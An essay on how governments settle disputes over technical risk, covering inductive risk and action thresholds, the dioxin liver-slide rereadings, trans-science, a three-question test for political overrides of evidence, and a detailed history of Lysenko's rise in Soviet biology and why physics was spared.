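# How political authorities settle disputes over technical risk, and when ideology overrides the evidence

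## What a technical risk dispute is, and where politics can enter it

A technical risk dispute is a disagreement among informed people about how likely or severe a harm is, when a public decision depends on the answer. Toxicologists may disagree about whether a solvent causes cancer at the concentrations workers breathe, or engineers about how often a reactor will fail. Experts can disagree for decades, but governments can rarely wait that long, because leaving a product on the market is also a decision. Eventually a body with public power (a party, a minister, an agency, a court, a trade tribunal) decides whose account to act on, a step called political adjudication.

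Every such settlement combines a finding of fact with a choice about which kind of error to risk more often. An agency can raise a false alarm by banning a harmless chemical or miss a hazard by permitting a harmful one. Better evidence makes both errors rarer, but someone still has to make that choice while any doubt remains. In law, the choice is set by an evidence standard, which specifies how much and what kind of evidence a claim of risk or safety needs, and a burden of proof, which determines who must produce that evidence and who loses if it falls short.

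Philosophers of science have argued since the late 1940s about whether scientists can supply the facts without also choosing which errors to risk. The answer matters politically, because if experts can deliver findings with no values in them, any trace of values is a sign of tampering. If they cannot, tampering is harder to recognise.

### Accepting a hypothesis or reporting a probability

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot avoid value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence was strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Someone checking that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient should want far more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt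 buckles. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic test, for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would follow, and whether any of them had thought about it in those terms.

Philosophers now call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, a term they owe to Carl Hempel.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted most of this reasoning and used it to argue against its first premise. Consider the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician wants to use the batch to inoculate a child, and a veterinarian wants to use it to inoculate a pet monkey. The same evidence might justify injecting the monkey but not the child, so a scientist who accepts the hypothesis for all purposes serves one of them badly.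 Applying the stricter standard to both would be wrong for the veterinarian. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, but should report their probabilities and let each user weigh the consequences of error.

Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that to announce that the probability is p is to accept the hypothesis that it is p, so scientists must still make a value judgement, now about whether to accept that hypothesis. Jeffrey replied that scientists have no more business accepting hypotheses about probabilities than any other kind. This seems to restate his position more than answer the objection, which he listed among the weightiest difficulties for his own view. He also conceded that his view needs a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to put into practice, and does not fit the way physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations, without a degree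 of confirmation. "These difficulties may be fatal," he wrote, though he thought they could not rescue Rudner's premise.

Jeffrey's point about many users still applies to public decisions. One estimate of a chemical's toxicity may go to a factory inspector, a water company and a court, and an error would have different consequences for each.

### The action threshold

On Jeffrey's division of labour, the user who receives the probability has a short calculation to do. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning what is lost by acting when there is no hazard. Let M be the cost of a missed hazard, meaning the extra loss from failing to act when there is one. Then:

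- expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × F
- expected cost of not acting = p × M

Acting is the cheaper course when (1 − p)F < pM. Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), and so the rule is to act if

**p > F / (F + M)**

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so nobody has to estimate either one in absolute terms.

The rule follows from a more general one that Jeffrey gave in a footnote and that doctors know well. *The threshold model revisited* traces the medical version to Pauker and Kassirer, who looked for the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with M and H with F gives the same expression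 as the rule. Thresholds vary widely in practice. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* observes that a clinician may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but will want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

Suppose two officials agree that a hazard has a 10% chance of being real. Anna thinks a missed hazard would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so F = 1 and M = 99, and her threshold for acting is 1/100, or 1%. Ben thinks the two errors are equally bad, so F = M and his threshold is 50%. By Anna's values, the expected harm is 0.9 from acting and 9.9 from not acting. By Ben's, with F and M both set at 1, it is 0.9 from acting and 0.1 from not acting. Anna therefore acts and Ben does not, even though they agree about the evidence.

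Suppose a new study then halves the probability to 5%. Neither of them changes position, and neither is being stubborn, because their disagreement stays the same at any probability between 1% and 50%. Each may still come to suspect the other of ignoring science. Anna's policy is a form of precaution, which means acting against a possible harm before the evidence is conclusive, and it rests on the same arithmetic as Ben's caution about regulating.

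The formula has a single F and a single M, but in most real disputes false alarms harm one group (a manufacturer, say) and missed hazards harm another. It also needs a number for p, and Jeffrey noted that the most influential school of statisticians in his day thought no number could be justified for many hypotheses. For such cases Abraham Wald had proposed the minimax rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey thought this rule too pessimistic as a general policy, since it treats nature as an opponent, but he granted that maximum caution is sometimes right and that nobody had a good account of when.

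### What goes into the number

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, used research on dioxin, an industrial pollutant, to argue that scientists make many value judgements when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. An official who then receives a figure of 10% may assume that all the value judgements are still to be made.

Statistical significance is the simplest case. Researchers who demand a bigger difference between dosed and undosed rats before they call it an effect will report fewer false positives and more false negatives. In a given experiment, they can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. False positives tend to lead to overregulation, which is expensive for industry, and false negatives to underregulation, which harms public health. Using more animals would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study with 200 rats already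 cost about $3 million.

Her most striking example is a set of rat liver slides that were read three times. In 1978 Richard Kociba and colleagues at Dow Chemical published a study of female rats that had eaten dioxin for two years, and regulators relied heavily on it. The pathologist Robert Squire reread the slides in 1980 at the request of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and a panel of seven pathologists reread them in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Douglas set out the counts of rats with liver tumours.

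| Daily dose (nanograms per kg) | 1978, Dow | 1980, for the EPA | 1990, for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

At the dose of 10 nanograms, the share of rats with tumours is 40%, 54% or 18%, depending on which reading of the slides is used. Part of the drop in 1990 may come from a new classification scheme that pathologists had adopted in the 1980s, but the seven pathologists could not agree even when using it and settled the slides by majority vote. Maine later relaxed its dioxin rules. All three readings show a statistically significant rise in tumours at the two higher doses, but they differ on the size of the effect, which a regulator needs to know to set a limit.

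Blind reading, the usual safeguard, could not fully work because the higher doses also caused visible liver damage, so pathologists could tell which slides came from high-dose rats. A pathologist who called every borderline slide benign, or every one malignant, could therefore foresee whether the error would make the rules looser or stricter. Interpreting the results also depended on an assumption about low doses. Some toxicologists assume that dioxin has a safe dose, and others that the risk shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero. The study was too small to show which is right, because fifty rats per group cannot reveal an increase of one tumour in a hundred. Countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not.

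Douglas argues against Jeffrey that the physician and the veterinarian never see most of these decisions and so cannot adjust for them. In her view, values may help a scientist decide how much evidence to demand, given the consequences of error. But because wanting a claim to be true is not a good reason to accept it, values may never replace evidence.

Some scholars dispute even that. Hudson, in *Should We Strive to Make Science Bias-Free*, objected that scientists try to remove non-epistemic factors, by which he meant influences that make a conclusion less likely to be true. Douglas and Kevin Elliott complained that he had misrepresented them, but he stood by his reading in *Rebuttal to Douglas and Elliott* (2022). Brian MacGillivray defended the value-free ideal in risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, granted that MacGillivray's criticisms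 defeat some versions of the argument from inductive risk, but answered that enquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

Hudson's worry has practical consequences. If a pathologist counts borderline slides as malignant to be safe, and an official who does not know this sets a low threshold to be safe, the same caution is applied twice and nobody has decided how much there should be in total. The remedy is to publish how many slides were borderline and what the count would be on either reading. Rudner recommended something close to this in 1953, when he wrote that objectivity lies at least in being precise about the value judgements an inquiry contains.

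### Questions that science can pose but cannot answer

Sometimes there is no defensible number to report. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg used "trans-scientific" to describe factual questions that can be stated in scientific language but that science cannot answer.

His best example is low-level radiation. Experiments at high doses showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, about the yearly dose regulators then considered acceptable, should raise the rate by 0.5%. Checking that prediction directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, or 195 million at 60%. Rare accidents raise a similar problem. Engineers can multiply the failure rates of components to estimate, for example, one catastrophe per 10 million reactor-years, but they cannot prove that they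 have thought of every way a reactor can fail, and it is impractical to test the estimate by running a thousand reactors for ten thousand years.

Weinberg saw that closely related questions could fall on different sides of the line between science and trans-science. He considered it settled science that a certain reactor would suffer a catastrophe if all its safety rods failed just as the turbine tripped and no further counter-measures were taken. Whether all the rods could ever fail together was trans-scientific, and competent experts disagreed about it. He thought hearings with cross-examination suited trans-scientific questions but not scientific ones. He also thought scientists' most important duty was to make clear where the science stops, and he complained that neither side in the radiation controversy of his day had been willing to do so.

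In a letter about the article, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, Harvey Brooks found the idea useful but wanted to separate questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. This distinction matters for politics because a government has good reason to return to a question it closed only for now, but none to return to one it closed as unanswerable in principle.

### Four places where politics can enter

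Politics can enter first through the choice of question. An agency that asks only whether nuclear plants carry a cancer risk will overlook the risks of the coal that people burn instead. Gough makes this complaint about campaigners in *Science, Risks, and Politics*, the introduction to an openly anti-regulatory collection. The complaint is fair, but an agency that asks only what a rule will cost similarly overlooks the rule's benefits. Governments are normally entitled to choose the question, but it becomes a problem when an official presents the answer to a narrow question as the answer to a broad one.

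Politics has its strongest claim in setting the **action threshold**, because F and M are matters of value and elected governments answer for them. Courts also play a part. In the 1980 benzene case, the US Supreme Court held that a regulator had to show a significant risk before tightening a workplace limit. In practice, people often argue about the threshold and the facts together. Weinberg reported that Soviet engineers long built pressurised-water reactors without containment shells, saying both that a catastrophic accident was not credible and that a shell would not hold if one happened. American engineers disagreed with them about how well shells work and how safe is safe enough.

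An official can influence the outcome through **the choice of experts**, even when every expert is honest. Anyone could get a low tumour count from the dioxin slides by citing the 1990 panel, or a high one by citing Squire. Whatever one thinks of Gough's politics, he is right that the scientists who select a risk model should represent the range of opinion about models, and that the people who chose the current model should not pick those scientists.

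Finally, politics can affect **the finding itself**. An override is a political decision that replaces or suppresses what the evidence supports, rather than one that sets the threshold. The Soviet leadership overrode the evidence on genetics in 1948, when it backed Trofim Lysenko's doctrine of heredity against the geneticists. One common cause of overrides is ideology, a set of political commitments that makes some factual conclusions welcome before anyone has heard the evidence.

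Overrides can also be small and bureaucratic. Mayo (1988) describes how, after the Reagan administration took office, new EPA staff reassessed the hazard data on formaldehyde instead of sending an existing recommendation forward for signature. In the resulting memorandum, assistant administrator John Todhunter left out the highest risk estimates, played down the rat studies that had found cancer, and stressed the human studies that had not. If the agency had said that the estimates stood but that regulation cost too much, it would have been openly setting a threshold. Giving less weight to rat studies is a defensible interpretive choice of the sort Douglas described. Omitting estimates is harder to defend because it prevents later readers from weighing them.

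Gough describes politics working in the opposite direction, where agencies accept a claim of danger on little evidence and then demand proof that the danger doesn't exist before they drop the claim. He adds that both scientists and politicians call such choices scientific to keep them out of political debate.

### Recognising an override

Holman and Wilholt, in *The new demarcation problem*, report a general consensus among philosophers working on values in science that values necessarily play some part in it, and they urge their colleagues to turn to separating legitimate influence from illegitimate. Nobody has an agreed criterion. *No One Solution to the "New Demarcation Problem"* (2022), which surveys fifty years of environmental and health policy, doubts that any single set of criteria drawn up in advance will do. A short test can still sort the plainer cases:

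1. Did the decision-maker fix the conclusion before hearing the evidence?
2. Did both sides face the same standard?
3. Could contrary evidence reopen the matter?

All three apply to the finding, not to the action. A minister may properly announce before any hearing that she will ban a food additive if the chance of serious harm is above 1%, because she is only setting the threshold for a ban. But if she announces that the chance is above 1% and then appoints a panel to confirm it, she has decided the finding in advance.

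A regulator who treats a missed hazard as much worse than a false alarm will ask for stronger proof of safety than of danger. This follows from the formula and is consistent with equal standards. The warning sign is unequal scrutiny of the same kind of evidence, as when an official rejects a study of fifty rats as too small because it found tumours, but relies on another study of the same size because it found none.

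That a decision survived new evidence proves little about whether it could be reopened, as Anna and Ben showed. It is more useful to ask whether the decision-maker can name a result that would change the finding, and whether anyone who obtained that result would have a way to submit it. Gough's favourite example, a US law requiring tests of chemicals for hormonal effects, illustrates the difficulty. The law stayed in place after one of the papers behind the alarm was retracted. Gough sees an assertion that no evidence could dislodge, but the law mainly required tests, which produce new evidence.

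A decision can fail all three questions and still be correct, because a dogmatic official may happen to be right, and a scrupulous process can pass them and reach a false conclusion. The answers also depend on what records survive, and they cannot establish motive. For example, some serious scientists, including Bruce Ames, have argued that the huge doses in rat experiments cause cancers that ordinary exposure would not. An official who sincerely agreed with them could have written the same memorandum as one doing a favour for the formaldehyde industry.

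## Soviet genetics, 1948, and why physics was spared

In August 1948 the Soviet government banned the teaching of genetics and made the doctrine of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, its official biology. By then the dispute had run for more than ten years and mixed questions about heredity with questions about crops.

The dispute was over whether living things pass on changes they acquire during their lives. Most geneticists believed they do not. Gregor Mendel had shown with peas that parents pass on traits through separate factors, later called genes, which can stay hidden for a generation and then reappear. August Weismann had argued that changes to the body do not reach the reproductive cells, and Thomas Hunt Morgan's school had traced genes to the chromosomes. On the older view, usually credited to Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a plant that changed in response to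 its surroundings could pass the change on to its seedlings. Some respectable biologists still believed this, especially in France and Germany.

Which methods would raise Soviet harvests, and how soon, was a separate question from how heredity works. A seed treatment might raise yields even if the next generation inherited nothing from it, and breeders might need many years to turn a correct theory of genes into better wheat. Lysenko treated the two questions as one, so a promise of more grain counted in favour of his theory of heredity.

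### Vernalization and the promises of the 1930s

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn because it needs cold before it will flower. In the late 1920s Lysenko, working at a plant-breeding station in Azerbaijan, moistened and chilled the seed so that farmers could sow it in spring and avoid losing the crop to frost. He called the treatment vernalization and claimed that it would greatly increase yields. He also believed that treated plants passed the change on to their descendants.

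The effect on flowering is real, and plant scientists still use his word for it. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) notes that researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had already been studying it since the nineteenth century, without seeing higher yields. The claim about inheritance was wrong. Later work showed that cold leaves chemical marks on certain plant genes, but these marks disappear when the plant forms seed, so each generation has to be exposed to cold again.

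Lysenko made his claim about yields in 1929, after the country had been through long periods of drought and famine (Soyfer, 2001). In November of that year four specialists, including the plant physiologist Nikolai Maksimov, wrote in a farming newspaper that vernalization looked promising and advised thorough testing before farms adopted it widely. The authorities ordered its immediate use in 1931. Geneticists were promising new crop varieties within four or five years, and Lysenko said he could produce them in two or three.

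A government facing hunger can reasonably act on a small chance of success, so the officials had a reason to try vernalization. They could have tried it on test plots for two seasons at little expense. Instead they applied it across the country without test plots, which took a great deal of labour and left nobody able to tell whether it worked.

By 1935 vernalization had proved laborious, and it sometimes did harm by reducing the share of seeds that germinated. Lysenko blamed enemies, and in February 1935 he told a congress of collective farmers that there was a class struggle over vernalization and that a class enemy was an enemy whether he was a scientist or not. Stalin, who was in the hall, called out "Bravo".

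### Farm questionnaires and missing controls

Much of Lysenko's evidence for vernalization came from questionnaires in which collective farm managers reported their harvests from fields sown with treated and untreated seed.

A survey that relies on farms to return forms can show a success that never happened. Suppose the treatment does nothing, and 100 farms each compare one treated field with one untreated field. Differences in soil and luck will make the treated field look better on about 50 of them. If 40 of those 50 farms return the form, but only 10 of the other 50 do, the survey will show success on 40 of the 50 farms that replied, or 80%. Managers in the 1930s also had good reason not to report that a method their government had ordered was failing.

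Lysenko's critics asked for standard field trials, in which an experimenter divides one field into strips, sows treated and untreated seed on the same day, repeats the comparison in several places over several years, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The breeder Petr Konstantinov ran trials of this kind and found almost no average gain from the treatment.

In his memoir of these years, *Trudnye gody sovetskoi biologii* ("The difficult years of Soviet biology"), the cytologist Vladimir Aleksandrov (1993) writes that most of Lysenko's followers had no notion of strict controls, adequate repetition or statistical reliability, and that Lysenko taught that the main condition for getting a result was to believe in it. Aleksandrov was a committed opponent of Lysenko, but he worked from detailed notes he had taken at the time. He lists about ten of Lysenko's recommendations,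 including planting potatoes in summer in the south and sowing winter wheat on unploughed stubble in Siberia. Officials imposed them on huge areas without proper trials, and as each one failed, Lysenko replaced it with another.

### From public debate to prison

Nikolai Vavilov, the country's most prominent geneticist, had travelled to about 50 countries to collect seeds for breeding. He was the first president of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences, founded in 1929, and an early patron of Lysenko. The government removed Vavilov from the presidency in 1935, and Lysenko took the post in 1938.

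Geneticists and Lysenko's supporters debated in public twice. The Lenin Academy held the first debate in December 1936, and the journal *Under the Banner of Marxism* organised the second in the autumn of 1939. According to the historian Nils Roll-Hansen, Lysenko still had wide support from genuine scientists at the first. *Epilogue to Lysenko debate* (Roll-Hansen, 2010) adds that to an outsider Lysenko's claims then carried as much scientific authority as those of his opponents. Aleksandrov remembered the debates as hopelessly unequal because Lysenko's side answered data with accusations of disloyalty.

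Those accusations could get people killed. Stalin's purges were at their height between the two debates, and the state shot 12 of the Lenin Academy's 52 full members between 1936 and 1938. One was its president, Aleksandr Muralov, who was shot soon after Lysenko complained at a meeting that the academy's leaders gave his work poor support. It is hard to say how many of these deaths were connected to genetics, since the state also killed people who had no part in the dispute. Borinskaya and colleagues say that no exact figures exist for geneticists or agronomists.

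In June 1939 Lysenko and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, complained in writing to the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet. The secret police arrested Vavilov in August 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in early 1943. At least 10 leading researchers at the plant institute he had headed were shot or died in prison, and 12 more survived years of prison or exile. Even so, universities continued to teach genetics and biologists continued to criticise Lysenko in print until 1948.

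### The session of August 1948

After the war Lysenko's position looked weak. Biologists and plant breeders sent the party's Central Committee many complaints about him, and leading biologists attacked his theories at conferences at Moscow State University. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who ran the Central Committee's science section and was the son of one of Stalin's closest colleagues, criticised Lysenko in a lecture to party officials.

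In October 1947 Lysenko wrote to Stalin about branching wheat, which he was growing from 200 grams of seed that Stalin had given him, and asked for help against the geneticists. Stalin replied four days later that Michurin's theory was the only scientific one in biology. Ivan Michurin was a fruit breeder who had died in 1935, and Lysenko had attached Michurin's name to his own doctrine. Lysenko promised 15,000 kilograms of branching wheat per hectare, about twenty times what Soviet farms usually got from ordinary wheat. He knew that previous attempts to grow branching wheat on farms had failed.

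To prepare for the Lenin Academy's session, the government added 35 full members by decree, bypassing the usual elections. According to Medvedev's *Stalin och Lysenko* (2003), Georgy Malenkov, a party secretary, sent Lysenko's draft address to Stalin on 23 July, and Malenkov and Lysenko went to the Kremlin on the night of 27 July to get it approved.

Stalin closely edited the draft of Lysenko's address, which discussed "bourgeois" genetics at length and claimed that every science belongs to a class. He struck out the section on bourgeois biology, changed "bourgeois" to "reactionary" or "idealist", and mocked the claim about class by asking in the margin about mathematics. He wanted to present Lysenko's biology as true for people of every class, not to defend the independence of science.

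The session ran from 31 July to 7 August 1948 before an audience of about 700. The verbatim record, VASKhNIL's *O polozhenii v biologicheskoi nauke* ("On the situation in biological science", 1948), shows that 72 people signed up to speak and 56 did. Only eight of them defended genetics. The geneticist Iosif Rapoport said that biology was on the threshold of understanding the gene, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA. Prezent answered that another geneticist had said much the same in that hall about ten years earlier, when asking for more time. He added that Lysenko's side would not debate the "Morganists" but would go on exposing them.

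One exchange did concern experimental evidence. The botanist Petr Zhukovskii could not see how a plant could inherit anything without chromosomes, and he suspected that accidental cross-pollination had spoiled Lysenko's grafting experiments. He promised to change his mind if Lysenko could show him real hybrids made by grafting. Lysenko presented tomatoes as evidence in his closing speech, published in English as *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948). He had grafted a variety with cut leaves and yellowish fruit onto one with broad, potato-like leaves and red fruit. Chromosomes do not cross a graft, so if seeds from the red-fruited plant gave offspring with the other variety's traits, something else had to be carrying heredity. Most of the seedlings resembled the red-fruited parent, but six had cut leaves, and several of those had yellow fruit. Lysenko argued that stray pollen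 could not explain the yellow fruit, since a cross between the two varieties always has red fruit in the first generation.

This argument is clever, but it relies on dominance, a principle of the Mendelian genetics Lysenko rejected. It also works only if the red-fruited plants were pure-bred. If they carried a hidden gene for yellow, pollen from the yellow variety would give yellow fruit in about half the offspring. A few misplaced seeds from the yellow variety could also explain the result, because they would grow into plants with cut leaves and yellow fruit. To rule out both explanations, Lysenko would have had to cover the flowers, grow ungrafted plants of each variety alongside, and count every seedling. In his speech he did not give the total number of seedlings or mention any ungrafted plants. He later complained in the speech that geneticists turned biology into "bare statistics".

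His argument was stronger when he talked about results. The geneticists themselves said that the new strains of wheat, millet and buckwheat they had made by multiplying chromosomes still yielded poorly. He also argued that several of the country's best grain varieties came from old-fashioned selection among local strains and owed nothing to Mendelian genetics. Earlier in the session, however, the physiologist Boris Zavadovskii had pointed out that farmers had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye varieties developed by geneticists. By then it was hard to tell who deserved the credit. Pavel Luk'ianenko, who had bred a rust-resistant wheat by genetic methods, told the session that he owed it to Michurin's biology.

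On the last morning the delegates voted unanimously to end the debate. Lysenko then said that a note had asked what the Central Committee thought of his report, and he answered that it had examined and approved it. The delegates gave him a standing ovation. Three of the eight defenders of genetics, including Zhukovskii, recanted before the session closed, and all the others except Rapoport did so later. Zhdanov had also recanted, in a letter to Stalin that *Pravda* printed that day. In the published text, *Zhdanov Letter to the Central Committee*, he apologised for having looked for "the rational seed" in the geneticists' views. Anton Zhebrak, another of the eight, explained in *Pravda* that he had defended his views while the party recognised both schools, but as a party member could not hold a position the Central Committee had called mistaken.

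The decision fails all three questions of the test for an override. Stalin had reached his conclusion nine months before the session, nobody scrutinized Lysenko's tomatoes the way Lysenko's allies scrutinized the geneticists' wheat, and nobody could reopen the matter after 7 August.

### Dismissals, and two famines

The purge of biology departments began within days. On 23 August the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought Lysenko's doctrine. Three days later the leadership of the Academy of Sciences, the country's main scientific body, issued a decree, published in English as *Michurinist Biology* (1948). The decree removed the physiologist Leon Orbeli as head of the biology division and the evolutionist Ivan Schmalhausen as director of his institute, and it closed a laboratory that studied chromosomes. Officials also had textbooks and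 collections of mutant strains destroyed.

Estimates of how many people were purged are uncertain. Borinskaya and colleagues quote Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics. By his count, universities dismissed 127 teachers, 66 of them professors, in the autumn of 1948 alone, and several thousand people lost their jobs, rank or leadership posts overall. Counts that include only geneticists come to about 300. At least three biologists killed themselves. Sergei Vavilov, the physicist who was president of the Academy of Sciences and Nikolai Vavilov's brother, publicly endorsed Lysenko but wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful". In exchange for the endorsement, he was allowed to manage the purge of the Academy's institutes, which lost fewer people than the universities did.

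The famine of 1932–33, which killed about 6 million people, was caused mainly by the forced collectivization of peasant farms and the state's seizure of grain, with drought and crop failures adding to the shortage. Popular accounts often blame Lysenko, but vernalized seed covered only a tiny part of Soviet farmland in 1932, and he did not yet run any institute. The famine did help his career, because afterward the agriculture minister, Yakov Yakovlev, told Vavilov to give him every assistance. The postwar famine, which killed about 2 million people, helped him in a similar way. Stalin needed someone to blame and someone who could promise more food, and Lysenko provided both.

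Lysenko certainly harmed farming later on, but historians cannot measure how much, because farms that applied his methods across whole districts kept no proper untreated plots for comparison. The same lack of controls had hidden his failures in the 1930s.

### The letter, the return and the dairy herd

Stalin's support for Lysenko began to weaken before Stalin died. In 1952, with his permission, a botanical journal published an article criticising Lysenko's views on how species arise. More criticism followed after Stalin's death in March 1953, but his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, liked Lysenko and believed his promises about crop yields.

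In October 1955 scientists appealed to the party leadership to end Lysenko's dominance. Aleksandrov and two colleagues, the botanist Daniil Lebedev and the geneticist Yuri Olenov, drafted a 21-page letter. More than 300 scientists signed it or supporting statements, and it became known as the Letter of Three Hundred. The signatories included leading physicists such as Lev Landau and Igor Tamm, as well as Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zel'dovich, who had helped build the Soviet bomb. Khrushchev reportedly called the letter outrageous. But Lysenko lost the presidency of the Lenin Academy in 1956, and over the next two years physics institutes of the Academy of Sciences set up laboratories where geneticists could work.

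This correction was only partial, because Lysenko remained Khrushchev's adviser on agriculture and was president of the Lenin Academy again in 1961–62. Criticising him was still risky. In June 1964 his ally Nikolai Nuzhdin, who had spoken for him at the 1948 session, stood for election to the Academy of Sciences. The physicist Andrei Sakharov argued against electing Nuzhdin, and the Academy rejected him. That October the party removed Khrushchev.

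Outsiders had not been able to examine Lysenko's own records until then. At his experimental farm near Moscow, which delegates had toured in 1948, he had been crossing large dairy cows with bulls from Jersey stock, a small breed with rich milk. He claimed that the high fat content would persist in later generations even as the share of Jersey ancestry fell, and other farms bought his bulls because of this claim. In 1965 a commission from the Academy of Sciences examined the farm's records. It found that milk production per cow had fallen over the previous decade, and that fat content dropped along with Jersey ancestry, as ordinary genetics predicts. Generous feeding and the removal of poor animals had made the herd look better than it was. The Academy published the findings, and Lysenko lost the directorship of its Institute of Genetics that year.

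The audit required no new science, and any competent agronomist could have done it ten years earlier if anyone had been able to order it. The reversal was slow even after the audit. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, ran the Lenin Academy from 1965 to 1978, and *Pravda* did not publish the 1955 letter until 1989.

### Ideology or the demand for results

The usual explanation is that Stalin suppressed genetics for ideological reasons. In this account, he held Lamarckian views, backed Trofim Lysenko, a biologist who shared them, and used the police and the party to silence everyone else. Critics who compare today's US vaccine policy with Lysenko's rise generally have this account in mind, and it fits the events of 1948 well.

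Roll-Hansen thinks this account leaves out how Lysenko got into a position to win. His *A lesson from Lysenkoism* (2010) points out that Lysenko's work on how temperature affects flowering drew serious attention at home and abroad in the early 1930s. Vavilov gave Lysenko's methods a prominent place in a treatise on plant breeding that he edited in 1935, and was still vigorously defending Lysenko in scientific debates that summer. Roll-Hansen puts much of the blame on Soviet science policy, which held that practice is the test of truth and in effect judged theories by their short-term economic results. Many scientists shared this view. He also finds it plausible that the leaders sincerely thought Lysenko was right and expected the rest of the world to agree eventually. Stalin's cuts to the talk of class science fit that reading, since a cynic would have had little reason to make them.

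Two facts limit this argument. In 1929, Maksimov and his colleagues recommended testing vernalization, and the authorities went ahead without the tests. Roll-Hansen asks why the leaders did not get better advice from their scientists, but on at least this occasion they did. A demand for practical results should also have ended Lysenko's influence by 1935, because vernalization was not producing them, and yields are easier to measure than most things in biology. He kept his influence because the people who judged the results had already committed themselves to the method, while those who measured them properly risked being called enemies. Roll-Hansen partly acknowledges this when he says that politics decided what counted as practice.

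The two accounts seem to explain different periods. Until about 1935 Lysenko was a promising but careless researcher, working on an unsettled problem for a government that wanted quick results, and honest scientists could support him. After that the evidence was against him, and he depended more and more on the police and the party. By 1948 there was little scientific doubt that genes existed, and Roll-Hansen himself calls the ban a paradigm case of illegitimate political intervention.

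Some Russian authors go much further in crediting Lysenko. Zhivotovsky (2014), in *Neizvestnyi Lysenko* ("The unknown Lysenko"), presents him as one of the founders of plant developmental biology in the country. Borinskaya and colleagues accuse Zhivotovsky of ignoring facts and distorting quotations. One can credit Lysenko's early work on flowering without accepting any of his later claims about genes.

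### The physics conference that never met

Physics nearly had a session of its own. From December 1948 an organising committee prepared a national conference of about 600 delegates, at which critics were to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics as idealist because, in their view, the theories made reality depend on the observer. Some of the critics were philosophers, and others were physicists at Moscow State University who had long been at odds with the leading theorists in the Academy of Sciences. The organisers postponed the conference several times, and in March 1949 the authorities cancelled it.

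The usual explanation for why physics was spared is the atomic bomb. Borinskaya and colleagues state flatly that only the military importance of nuclear research prevented the physics conference. In a well-known story, Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the bomb project, asked its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, whether relativity and quantum mechanics had to be abandoned. Kurchatov answered that abandoning them would mean abandoning the bomb. The timing fits, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949 and disrupting the physicists' work around then would have been especially harmful. But the story comes from later recollections, not from any record of the decision.

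Other accounts give the bomb a smaller role. Roll-Hansen stresses more that physics had a well-established theoretical tradition, while genetics and plant physiology were young and contested. He mentions nuclear technology as a further argument in favour of physics. Aleksandrov credits the physicists and chemists themselves with fighting off the attacks. He adds that it is much easier to pass for an expert in biology than in physics, and that the authorities would trust anyone who promised to save their farms, as a desperately ill patient trusts any healer.

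Other fields also suggest that the bomb is an incomplete explanation. Kojevnikov (1997), in *Igry stalinskoi demokratii i ideologicheskie diskussii v sovetskoi nauke* ("Games of Stalinist democracy and ideological discussions in Soviet science"), studies the series of such discussions held between 1947 and 1952, which did not all end the same way. In linguistics, Stalin intervened in 1950 against the officially favoured doctrine of Nikolai Marr, although the field had no military value. In chemistry, which was useful to the military, a conference in 1951 condemned the theory of resonance, a way of describing chemical bonds. Military value was therefore neither necessary for a field to escape the dominant dogma nor enough to protect all of its theories.

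The bomb probably explains why the authorities cancelled the conference when they did, but it explains less well why physics had no Lysenko. Nobody had a rival physics that promised a bomb in half the time. If someone had, a successful test would have been harder to fake than a collective farm's harvest report, because Beria could tell whether the bomb had exploded.

A similar attack on physics had already failed in Germany, and the atomic bomb does not explain that failure. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates, promoted "German physics" and denounced relativity and much of quantum theory as Jewish. In 1937 the SS newspaper attacked Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, as a "white Jew". Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, cleared him in July 1938, five months before chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission. The movement still kept Heisenberg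 out of a professorship in Munich in 1939, which went to an engineer who opposed modern theory. But at a debate in Munich in 1940 its own representatives conceded that relativity and quantum mechanics were accepted parts of physics, and its influence soon faded.

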